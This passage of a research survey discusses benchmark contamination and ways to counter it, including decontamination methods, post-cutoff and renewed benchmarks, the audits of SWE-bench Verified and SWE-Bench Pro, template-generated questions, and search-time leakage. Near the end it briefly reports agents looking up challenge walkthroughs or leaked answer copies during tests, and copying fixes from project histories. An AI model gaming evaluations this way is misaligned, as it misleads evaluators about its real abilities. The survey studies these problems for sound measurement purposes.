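Every comparison of methods here comes from researchers promoting a method of their own, and methods tend to do better in tests run by their developers. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that patching changed Llama 2's MMLU scores by less than 2 points, while Chai and colleagues measured utility drops of up to 19 points on Llama 3 and 26 on Qwen2.5. Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks used to locate the neurons. Most of the tested models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all were contaminated through fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to large models whose pre-training data contained a few copies of the test material.

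TED, shortcut-neuron patching, attention bypassing and DeconIEP reach evidence level 3 because other teams tested them on deliberately contaminated models, but none reaches level 4. Dong and colleagues applied TED to ChatGPT, and Zhu and colleagues patched 19 public models, but neither team had clean versions of these models to check the corrected scores against.

| Method | Access needed | Measured effect | Main cost | Evidence level |
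|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | Black-box | Removed 4% of the inflation on TruthfulQA; scored 5% instead of 72% on GSM8K after heavy contamination | 51 answers per question | 3 |
| LNE-Blocking | Token probabilities and control over which tokens the model may choose | 49% instead of 56% on GSM8K after heavy contamination | Two answers per question; lowers clean models' scores | 2 |
| Shortcut neurons | White-box, with the base model | Removed 33% of the inflation on TruthfulQA and 67% on MMLU | 78 hours on three A100 processors to locate the neurons for each architecture | 3 |
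| Attention bypassing | White-box | Removed 77% of the inflation on TruthfulQA and 64% on MMLU | Accuracy up to 16 points lower on an unrelated test | 3 |
| DeconIEP | White-box, with a reference model | Removed 88% of the inflation on TruthfulQA and 52% on MMLU | A generator to train for each model; about 10 points lost on unleaked questions | 3 |
| UBD | Output probabilities from five copies of the model; weights to retrain it | Within 1.5 points of the clean Llama model on leaked questions | Five training runs; 12 to 18 points lost on unleaked questions | 2 |

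The percentages of inflation removed are for Chai and colleagues' Llama 3 model.

Only TED works on a closed model, and it is the least reliable of the methods that other teams have tested. The methods that use a reference model suit public models fine-tuned from an open base. They can't help much if the leak happened before the base model was released, because the reference will have memorised the answers too. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. Chai and colleagues found that DeconIEP still worked when up to 30% of the test questions had leaked to the reference, but a widely copied benchmark may have leaked in full. UBD needs no reference, but the developer must release several separately trained copies of the model. For a leak in pre-training, that would presumably mean repeating the pre-training.

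## Replacing old questions with newly written ones

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that didn't exist when its training ended, so evaluators can limit its test to questions dated after its training cutoff. To compare several models, they have to use questions dated after the latest cutoff. If one model's data end in January and another's in June, only questions from July onwards are new to both.

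Using newly written questions rules out exact and reworded copies, and the evaluator needs no access to the model's weights or training data. It doesn't prevent soft contamination by older exercises that resemble the new questions, or stop an agent from looking up an answer online during the test.

### Where the new questions come from

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes programming problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its contest date. It leaves out problems with images and those with several correct answers, because a program grades each solution by comparing its output with the expected one. Thousands of people have already attempted the problems, so an unclear one would probably have been noticed. The tests are less certain, because LeetCode doesn't publish its own and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the programs that generate test inputs.

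The evaluator then chooses which problems to count for each model, based on their dates. If a developer hasn't published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is the safe choice, but when such a model comes out, there are no problems to test it on yet.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, including mathematics, reasoning and data analysis, but applies dates less strictly. Its sources include recent competitions, news articles, film synopses and research abstracts. In one task, a program adds misspellings to a new abstract, and the model has to restore the original text. Every question has a fixed correct answer, so no language model has to judge the responses.

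The plan for LiveBench was to replace about a sixth of its roughly 1,000 questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole benchmark would be renewed about every six months. New questions stay private for their first month. The benchmark is still in use. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), for example, analyses its results for 58 models in seven categories.

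LiveBench gives every model the same questions regardless of its training cutoff, so a recently trained model may have seen some of them. Some questions also come from older public material, such as the 2023 mathematics contest problems in the first version. These were reworded and their answers reordered, which is weak protection if a model has trained on the originals. White and colleagues therefore call the benchmark "contamination-limited" rather than contamination-free.

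Software-engineering tasks are harder to collect because each one needs a working copy of the project. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the whole process:

1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to reported issues in more than 30,000 repositories, mostly written in Python.
2. They kept those that resolved a single issue, changed no more than 15 files and added or modified tests. About 153,400 remained.
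3. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, correcting them when an error occurred. This produced a working set-up for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
4. A program ran the new tests before and after the human fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, and all of those that failed had to pass after it.
5. A second language model, trained on human reviews of older tasks, labelled each task's clarity, difficulty and test quality.

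This left 21,336 tasks, of which 294 went into the first version of the benchmark. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves with the same prompts and tools, and add new tasks continuously.

The last step is the weakest. The model's labels for test quality agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. Its labels for clarity agreed 79% of the time, no better than the 80% from always choosing the more common label. The pipeline can therefore confirm that the human fix passes the tests, but it can't reliably determine whether a different correct fix would pass.

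In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) present a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, with planned monthly updates. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers repeat the test runs and drop tasks with inconsistent results. They also install only software package versions that existed at the time of the original code, since newer ones often break old projects.

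### New questions about old knowledge

A newly written question can still ask about an old fact. A question based on a news article from this month will postdate every model's cutoff, but if it asks where a politician mentioned in the article was born, most models may already know the answer. This objection motivated AntiLeak-Bench, which Chen and colleagues list among dynamic tests of reading comprehension.

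AntiLeak-Bench uses Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts started and stopped being true, to find facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. If a footballer changed clubs after the cutoff, for example, the evaluator gives the model a recent passage about the player and asks for the current club. A model that relies on memory will name the old club, so a correct answer should come from the passage.

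This works for reading comprehension but not for most other abilities. A new contest problem usually needs a known algorithm, and a new bug is often in code that a model has seen. Excluding everything the model might already know would remove most of what these benchmarks are meant to test. For such tasks, a question's date can show only that the model hasn't seen that question.

### Scores before and after a cutoff

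If a model has memorised old questions, its score should fall on questions published after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues looked for such drops on problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Their results are dated but remain some of the clearest evidence for this method.

| Model | Dates compared | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 33B, base version | LeetCode problems from May and September 2023 | From about 60% to about 0% |
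| GPT-4o | LeetCode problems before and after its stated cutoff in late 2023 | A visible drop, with no figure given |
| Codestral | Problems up to January 2024 and from February 2024 | From 36.5% to 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (cutoff April 2023) | All months | No marked drop |
| Claude 3 (cutoff August 2023) | All months | No marked drop |

A drop could also mean that the newer problems were harder, but two comparisons count against this explanation for DeepSeek. Harder problems should also have lowered the score of GPT-4 Turbo, whose training ended before any of the problems appeared, but it showed no similar drop. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the leak involved LeetCode specifically. DeepSeek's developers acknowledged possible contamination from LeetCode.

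The size of the DeepSeek drop is less certain than its direction, because each month had only about 18 LeetCode problems. The evidence for Codestral is weaker still. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, the margin of error on the difference would be up to about 9 points, slightly more than the 8.2-point drop.

Evaluators can correct for difficulty with a control model whose cutoff is earlier than both periods. If a is the tested model's accuracy and b the control's, then:

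inflation ≈ (a_before - a_after) - (b_before - b_after)

Suppose the tested model's score falls from 60% to 40% and the control's from 50% to 42%. Harder problems would explain 8 of the 20 points, leaving 12 that may come from contamination. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is more plausible if the models are about equally good.

White and colleagues report that average scores fell by about 1.2% over LiveBench's first two updates. They deliberately replaced easy tasks, so the drop isn't evidence of contamination. Model rankings barely changed, with a correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, but a high correlation was to be expected because most questions stayed the same.

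In more recent work on software engineering, Zhang and colleagues tested three agent systems with four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same combination of agent and model consistently did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, which they interpret as possible overfitting to the older benchmark. Badertdinov and colleagues likewise concluded that some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified might be inflated.

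But these comparisons change more than the date. SWE-bench-Live covers 93 repositories and SWE-bench only 12, so its projects may be harder or less familiar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data may also have included issues from early 2024. Comparing old and new issues from the same repositories, with a control model, would separate these explanations better.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

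The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks based on real issues. Some had unclear descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The benchmark became a standard measure in model announcements. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark, and then stopped reporting scores on it.

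To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorized details. All three models could reproduce parts of the fix or description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition added in one Django fix when given only a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized.

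The audit of the tests covered only the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task for the code checker Pylint required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
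- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. A task for the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though it is sometimes taken to apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives as its own earlier estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

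Faulty tasks lower scores, while contamination raises them. If the 82 faulty tasks were all impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model without any leaked knowledge could score at most 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was close to the limit. A contaminated model can exceed that limit because it may know details that the descriptions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add 6.2 points if it solved them all in one scored run. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses.

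The 6.2 points are also not an estimate of the total inflation. On an ordinary task, a model may have remembered a fix it could have worked out anyway, and OpenAI had no uncontaminated version of the model to show how often this happened. OpenAI's evidence therefore proves exposure and bad tests, but doesn't measure the overall effect of contamination.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had four maintainers of the original projects review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Such passes overstate a model's usefulness even if the task was not in its training data.

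### What came after it

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI introduced in September 2025 as resistant to contamination. In OpenAI's checks, models had memorized far less of it, and none could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that software agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

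The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged 9.4% of the tasks to be broken mainly because their tests check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete fix. A model that failed all the other broken tasks could score at most about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the solutions, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 already mentioned signs of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

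No single benchmark has become the standard replacement. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It switched to DeepSWE, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as 113 expert-checked problems from private code. The coding company Cognition offers another successor, FrontierCode. The best model in its *Introducing FrontierCode*, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part.

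OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Collecting new GitHub issues every month, which is almost the opposite approach, would have reduced memorisation, but the new tasks would still have come with tests written to check one particular change.

### What renewal costs

Good new questions are scarce. LiveCodeBench gained about 39 problems a month in its first year. An evaluator testing a model two months after its training cutoff would have about 78 new problems, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Waiting longer would allow more questions to accumulate, but a newer model may be released in the meantime.

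Careful checking adds to the work. Zhang and colleagues note that another benchmark of 1,632 coding tasks took 68 expert annotators about a year. Even three reviews per task left at least 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Automated collection takes much less work, but its checks seem least reliable at catching these faults.

A model's training cutoff may be unknown, and it may move, since a developer can update a model with newer data without changing its name. A question that was new to the model in March may not be new in June. Evaluators need to report the test date and exact model version with each score, and a cautious evaluator would also use only questions written at least some months after the stated cutoff.

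Replacing questions also makes scores hard to compare over time. If one model scored 30% on last year's questions and a newer model scores 40% on this year's, the ten-point difference is weak evidence of progress, because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. The remedy is to run older models on the new questions, as White and colleagues do for 40 to 50 models at a time, but this becomes impossible when a company withdraws an old model.

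### Should renewal become the norm?

The case for replacing old questions is that public ones lose their value quickly and nobody can make a model's developer filter them out of training data. Chen and colleagues describe a general move from static to dynamic benchmarks for this reason, though they found no agreed criteria for judging the quality of dynamic benchmarks. Ganhotra describes a cycle in coding in which a fixed benchmark becomes popular, scores approach the maximum and a new benchmark replaces it. On this view, it is better to update a benchmark regularly than to wait for it to fail.

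Al-Lawati and colleagues object that constant updates take a lot of work and leave no stable baseline for measuring progress. Keeping the same questions also gives people time to find mistakes. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, and a question used for only six months may be replaced before anyone notices that its answer is wrong.

But keeping the questions fixed isn't enough to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI upgraded the tools and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs in February 2026, and scores rose significantly on the same tasks. It had to retest the main models, much as it would have with new questions.

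The two approaches can work together. KoLA, a test of world knowledge that Cheng and colleagues describe, combines stable sources such as Wikipedia with recent material. Evaluators could similarly keep a fixed, private set of questions to measure progress over the years and use fresh ones to compare current models. Renewal seems most worthwhile in fields such as programming contests, where people already produce dated questions that many others check. For software engineering, a small set of carefully written private tasks may be more useful than many doubtful ones released each month. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and leakage checks, which would help with either kind of benchmark.

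### Access, effect and evidence

Scoring by date reaches evidence level 4. Jain and colleagues measured drops in naturally contaminated models, with GPT-4 Turbo as a control. In an independent translation experiment, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues deliberately leaked test data, which raised scores on the old test far more than on the following year's.

LiveBench's high correlations show that rankings are stable, but they don't show an effect on contaminated scores. The comparisons with SWE-bench don't separate contamination from differences between repositories. Both therefore stay at level 1.

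| Method | Access needed | Measured effect | Main cost | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only on questions after the cutoff, as in LiveCodeBench | Black-box, plus a reliable cutoff date | DeepSeek's base model fell from about 60% to about 0% on LeetCode problems; no marked drop for the control | Few questions for recent models | 4 |
| Replacing part of the benchmark regularly, as in LiveBench | Black-box | None on contaminated scores; rankings correlated above 0.997 between versions | New questions and repeated runs of 40 to 50 models | 1 |
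| Continuous collection of coding tasks, as in SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live | Black-box, plus a working copy of each project | Lower scores than on SWE-bench, for reasons that may include harder projects | Computation, and faulty tests that automated checks miss | 1 |

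## Generating questions from templates and programs

A program can produce thousands of new questions in seconds, much faster than people can write good ones. It fills in the blanks in a template, applies conditions that keep the question sensible, and computes the answer, so nobody has to check each answer as they do when a language model rewrites a question. Evaluators also don't need to know a model's training cutoff, since they can generate a fresh test on the day they need it.

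### One template from blank to score

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of GSM8K's word problems into templates. One problem is about a phone booth where a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A template for this problem could read:

"A call from a [place] costs $[p] per minute. After [k] minutes, the price drops to $[q] per minute. How much does a call of [n] minutes cost?"

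With value ranges chosen here for illustration, the generator works as follows:

1. It has a list of allowed values for each blank. There are four places, p and q run from 0.20 to 0.90 in steps of 0.10, k is 10, 20 or 30, and n runs from 40 to 90 in steps of 10.
2. It draws a value for each blank and rejects the draw unless q is less than p, because otherwise the price doesn't drop.
3. Suppose it draws a hotel room, p = 0.70, k = 20, q = 0.40 and n = 50. It puts these values into the text.
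4. It computes the answer as kp + (n - k)q = 14 + 12 = 26.
5. The evaluator takes the final number from the model's response and gives a point if it is 26. A model that recites the memorised 31 gets nothing.

There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of prices, and 28 of them meet the condition. With 3 × 6 = 18 pairs of times, this makes 28 × 18 = 504 sets of numbers, or 2,016 questions with the four places. Changing the place doesn't change the calculation, so only 504 of the questions differ mathematically.

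A mistake in a template spoils every question made from it. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore check that the original numbers satisfy the template's conditions and produce the original answer, and they read ten random questions from each template. They also review any question that fewer than two of the tested models answer correctly. Many of their templates also require the answer to be a whole number. The phone template always meets this requirement, because ten minutes at ten cents each cost a dollar.

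### What GSM-Symbolic found, and what became of it

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions and ran 25 models on the resulting 50 tests. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new tests. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names in a question affected scores less than changing the numbers.

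Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone can produce such a range. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its best score on 50 tests of 100 questions each will be about 18 points above its worst, on average.

The evidence for these drops is also weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change, and for five of those the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Długosz and colleagues also found that the generated questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although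 Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. After accounting for this, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant. Some of the other drops may still be real, since a comparison with only 100 original questions can easily miss a gap of a few points.

Those models all date from 2024 or earlier. In *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025), DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each scored about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and did similarly on GSM8K, so the gap has nearly disappeared for larger models. Smaller models still do worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 78% to 80% on GSM-Symbolic after fine-tuning with the paper's own method, and all three scored higher on GSM8K.

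### Graphs that change the solution too

A template changes the numbers but keeps the solution steps. DyVal, a generator that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, also changes the steps. It builds a random directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Fixed rules then turn the graph into sentences.

A small arithmetic graph might start with A = 3, B = 5 and C = 2, with arrows from A and B to D and from D and C to E. If the program assigns addition to D and multiplication to E, the question defines D as the sum of A and B and E as the product of D and C, and the model must find E. The answer is (3 + 5) × 2 = 16. Another draw might have more points, other operations or different arrows. The evaluator controls the difficulty by setting the size of the graph.

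Other generators in the survey build route-planning problems from random graphs, or create random tables and random database queries to run on them. All of these methods are limited to questions that a program can answer, which excludes most of law, history and medicine. The questions are also artificial, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles an ordinary word problem.

### Changing programs without changing what they do

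Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, generate variants of existing code. One of their sources is CRUXEval, which has 800 short Python functions, each with an input for which the model has to predict the output. Their program makes these changes:

- It renames variables, for example from `lists` to `var1` or a random string.
- It replaces a constant with a sum, such as 5 with 7 - 2.
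- It turns a "for" loop into a "while" loop.
- It adds a condition that is always true, such as (8 > 6) or (8 < 6).

To imitate a leak, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on CRUXEval, which roughly tripled its score on the original questions. The fine-tuned model scored lower on all three combinations of changes they tried. The training had almost no effect on its score for the combination of new loops, new constants and random variable names. They describe the effect on their variants overall as moderate, so the training evidently still inflated scores somewhat on the other two combinations, which both add conditions.

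This is encouraging, but the variants are much harder even without a leak. DeepSeek V3, which the researchers didn't train, scored 65.8% on the original and between 45.9% and 52.2% on the three combinations. Replacing constants alone lowered its score by 19 points, while renaming variables lowered it by less than 3. If memorised code were the main cause of the drop, renaming should have had a larger effect. Extra arithmetic is a simpler explanation. StarCoder2 3B, which is twice the size of the Qwen model, scored only 16.6% on the combination least affected by the leak, so a small model may do badly on it regardless of what it has memorised.

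The comparison with the original scores isn't quite fair either, because the original score covers all 800 functions, while the loop variant covers only the 306 with a suitable loop, which are probably harder than average. Another weakness is that the correct output never changes, so a model that has learned to associate a particular input with its output can still answer correctly. In a word problem, new numbers make the old answer wrong.

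### New stories for the same algorithm

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) generates programming tasks by keeping the algorithm of an existing task and changing the story. For example, one task is to split a string of words separated by commas or spaces. In a generated version, a programmer working on a recommendation system must break users' posts into keywords.

Language models rewrite each programming task in four steps. One model proposes settings such as banking or healthcare, and the program picks one at random. A second gives each input of the function a meaning in that setting. A third writes the new version, and a fourth checks that it still matches the original task and its solution. If it doesn't, the process starts again. The original tests still apply to the new version. In a manual check, 95% of the tasks rewritten by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals,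 compared with only 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To measure the effect of a leak, Chen, Pusarla and Ray fine-tuned small models on the original tasks. They report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If c of n attempts pass, it is:

Pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 passes in 10 attempts, Pass@3 is 1 - 56/120 = 53%. They calculate their own measure, DyPass@k, from attempts at different generated versions of a task instead of repeated attempts at the same one.

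| Model | Pass@3 | DyPass@3 | Pass@10 | DyPass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the leak | 82% | 13% | 85% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% | 48% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the leak | 88% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The leak raised the ordinary scores by 41 to 60 points but didn't raise the DyPass scores. With ten attempts, DyPass fell by 9 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, about a third of each score, though Chen, Pusarla and Ray call the fall slight. Heavy training on a few tasks may have damaged the models, or made their answers so alike that extra attempts help less. DyPass could then measure the damaged model accurately, but it underestimates what the model would have scored without the leak.

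They also compared scores on the original and generated tasks for models they hadn't trained. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was an outlier on both benchmarks. They suspect contamination but can't confirm it, because there is no clean version of the model to compare it with.

### What makes a good generator

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for dynamic benchmarks in their survey. Two of the survey's authors also built DyCodeEval. The table applies the criteria to the phone template.

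| Criterion | How they measure it | The phone template |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Agreement between the stated answers and the true ones | Complete, unless the template has a mistake |
| Scalability | Questions generated per original question and unit of cost | 2,016 questions, but a person has to write the template |
| Collision | Share of questions that two generated sets have in common | Low, as calculated below |
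| Stable complexity | Variance in difficulty between generated sets | Good, since every question takes the same steps |
| Diversity | Difference in wording from the original, and between sets | Poor, since only the place and the numbers change |
| Interpretability | No formula; people should be able to follow how the questions arise | Good |

They rate DyVal as meeting all six at least in part. GSM-Symbolic fails on scalability, presumably because each template takes manual work.

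The measure of stable complexity compares generated sets with one another, not with the original benchmark, so it would be close to zero even if every generated set were harder than the original by the same amount. It therefore wouldn't reveal a shift like the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

For collision, let D be the original benchmark and D_i and D_j two sets generated from it. Then:

Collision rate = average over all pairs i ≠ j of |D_i ∩ D_j| / |D|

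If each set contains one question from the phone template, the chance that two sets have the same one is 1 in 2,016, or about 0.05%. In a benchmark with 100 templates of this size, the chance would be the same for each template, so there would be an average of one shared question for about every 20 pairs of sets.

The collision rate rises if an evaluator takes many questions from one template. Two sets of 50 different phone questions would share 50 × 50 / 2,016 = 1.2 questions on average, or 2.5% of each set. Counting questions with the same numbers but different places as the same raises this to about 10%. Adding names and places to a template therefore lowers the collision rate without making the questions newer in substance.

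DyCodeEval has 50 settings with 50 contexts each, or 2,500 combinations per task. After M versions of a task, the probability that at least two have the same combination is about:

1 - exp(-(M² - M) / (2 × 2,500))

For 60 versions this is already 51%. The formula is an approximation that gives slightly low values, although Chen, Pusarla and Ray present it as an upper limit. Two versions with the same setting and context may still differ in wording.

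### When a model learns the template

Collision counts shared questions, but all 2,016 phone questions are solved by the same formula, kp + (n - k)q. A developer who trains a model on 100 of them has used only 5% of the possible questions, but the model may have learned to apply the formula whenever it reads about phone charges. The other 95% would then test little beyond arithmetic. This is distributional contamination, and Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that semantic duplicates raise scores on unseen questions suggests that the risk is real. DyCodeEval has the same problem because every version of a task needs the same algorithm.

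Public generators make such training easy. Chen and colleagues warn that published questions made by fixed rules can contaminate models in this way. GSM-Symbolic's templates and its 5,000 generated questions are public, and the questions can leak like those of any static benchmark. Reasoning Gym, a collection of task generators, also includes the templates, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), a study of training methods, uses that version as a task.

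To tell a learned template from real skill, an evaluator can change the steps of the solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with the phone question by adding clauses:

| A 60-minute call | Correct answer | Answer from the old formula |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 a minute, then $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 | $31 |
| The price also drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 | $31 |
| Bills over $10 also get a 25% discount | $18 | $31 |

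All the models did worse as clauses were added. That alone doesn't prove that they had learned templates, because longer problems are harder anyway. A suspect model probably relied on the template if it does about as well as a clean model on the simplest version but its score drops much more on the longer ones.

*From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino et al., 2025) shows why both kinds of question are needed. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K scores, but with the standard training method and one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on GSM-Symbolic's version with two extra clauses fell from 59% to 20%. Template learning may not have been the cause, because a reward that accounted for answer length reduced the fall. With modified training and no worked example, accuracy on the same harder questions rose from 30% to 67%, which is better evidence of real skill.

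Mirzadeh and colleagues also added remarks that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points on questions with such remarks. Some models improved a lot when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Others didn't improve and still couldn't tell which numbers to use, although the examples showed the complete method.

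Keeping some templates private would give a more general test. The evaluator generates new numbers for both public and private templates and compares the model's scores on the two sets. A clean model's scores control for differences in difficulty, as in comparisons of questions from before and after a cutoff. If the tested model favors the public templates more than the clean model does, the extra gap probably comes from familiarity with them. If a model does equally well on both sets, its skill extends at least to other problems of that type.

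An experimenter who controls the training can test this directly by training a model on variants from half of the templates and testing it on all of them. Better scores on new numbers in the training templates would show only that the model had learned those templates, while improvement on the other half would show that it had learned something more general.

### Access, effect and evidence

All of these methods need only black-box access. GSM-Symbolic stays at level 1 because nobody had established that the models whose scores fell were contaminated, and larger numbers in the questions explain part of the fall. The two code generators reach level 2 because their developers tested them on small, deliberately contaminated models. In both tests, the models were trained on the original questions rather than on many generated variants, so the results don't show how well the generators resist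 a model that has learned the template.

| Method | Measured effect | Main cost | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number templates, as in GSM-Symbolic | None on models known to be contaminated; significant changes for 8 of 20 open models | People have to write and check each template | 1 |
| Random graphs, as in DyVal | None reported in the survey by Chen and colleagues | Artificial questions, limited to what a program can answer | 1 |
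| Code changes that preserve the output | A leak tripled the original score but had almost no effect on the best combination of changes | Variants are up to 28 points harder for untrained models on CRUXEval | 2 |
| New stories for the same algorithm, as in DyCodeEval | A leak raised Pass@3 from 22% to 82%, while DyPass@3 fell from 17% to 13% | A strong language model to write the tasks, about 5% of which are inconsistent | 2 |

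## Stopping models from finding the answers during a test

Filtering training data, rewriting questions and generating new ones all deal with what a model learned before the test. They don't stop a model that can search the web or read files during the test from finding answers it never learned. Angulo and colleagues point out that an agent can find even a benchmark that was generated and posted the same day.

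CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its own test logs that models had looked up walkthroughs for cybersecurity challenges and newer versions of the code for coding tasks. CAISI calls this solution contamination. Even without the web, a model may find answers in the test environment, in later commits, configuration files or other material left over in the container.

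### How often agents find the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. They counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a page from the dataset site Hugging Face with the benchmark's name in its address. By this measure, about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of GPQA leaked. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are gated, but other users had uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the canary string. One agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with a different one it found in such a copy.

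The count is rough because the program ignored leaks on sites other than Hugging Face and, for Humanity's Last Exam, searched for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which seems to mean percentage points. If so, blocking the site would lower the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 0.5 points (0.034 × 15), because 3.4% of its questions were leaked. That is much smaller than the 2.2-point gap between two of OpenAI's models, which Han and colleagues cite when they warn that a 3% leak could change a ranking. The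 3% is the share of questions affected, not the change in score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on a wider range of sites. Deep research agents search in many steps and combine what they find. The study distinguishes three levels of leakage:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or an exam site. The agent may not have opened the page.
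- In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question, or the text behind it, without the answer.
- In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves the question together with the correct answer.

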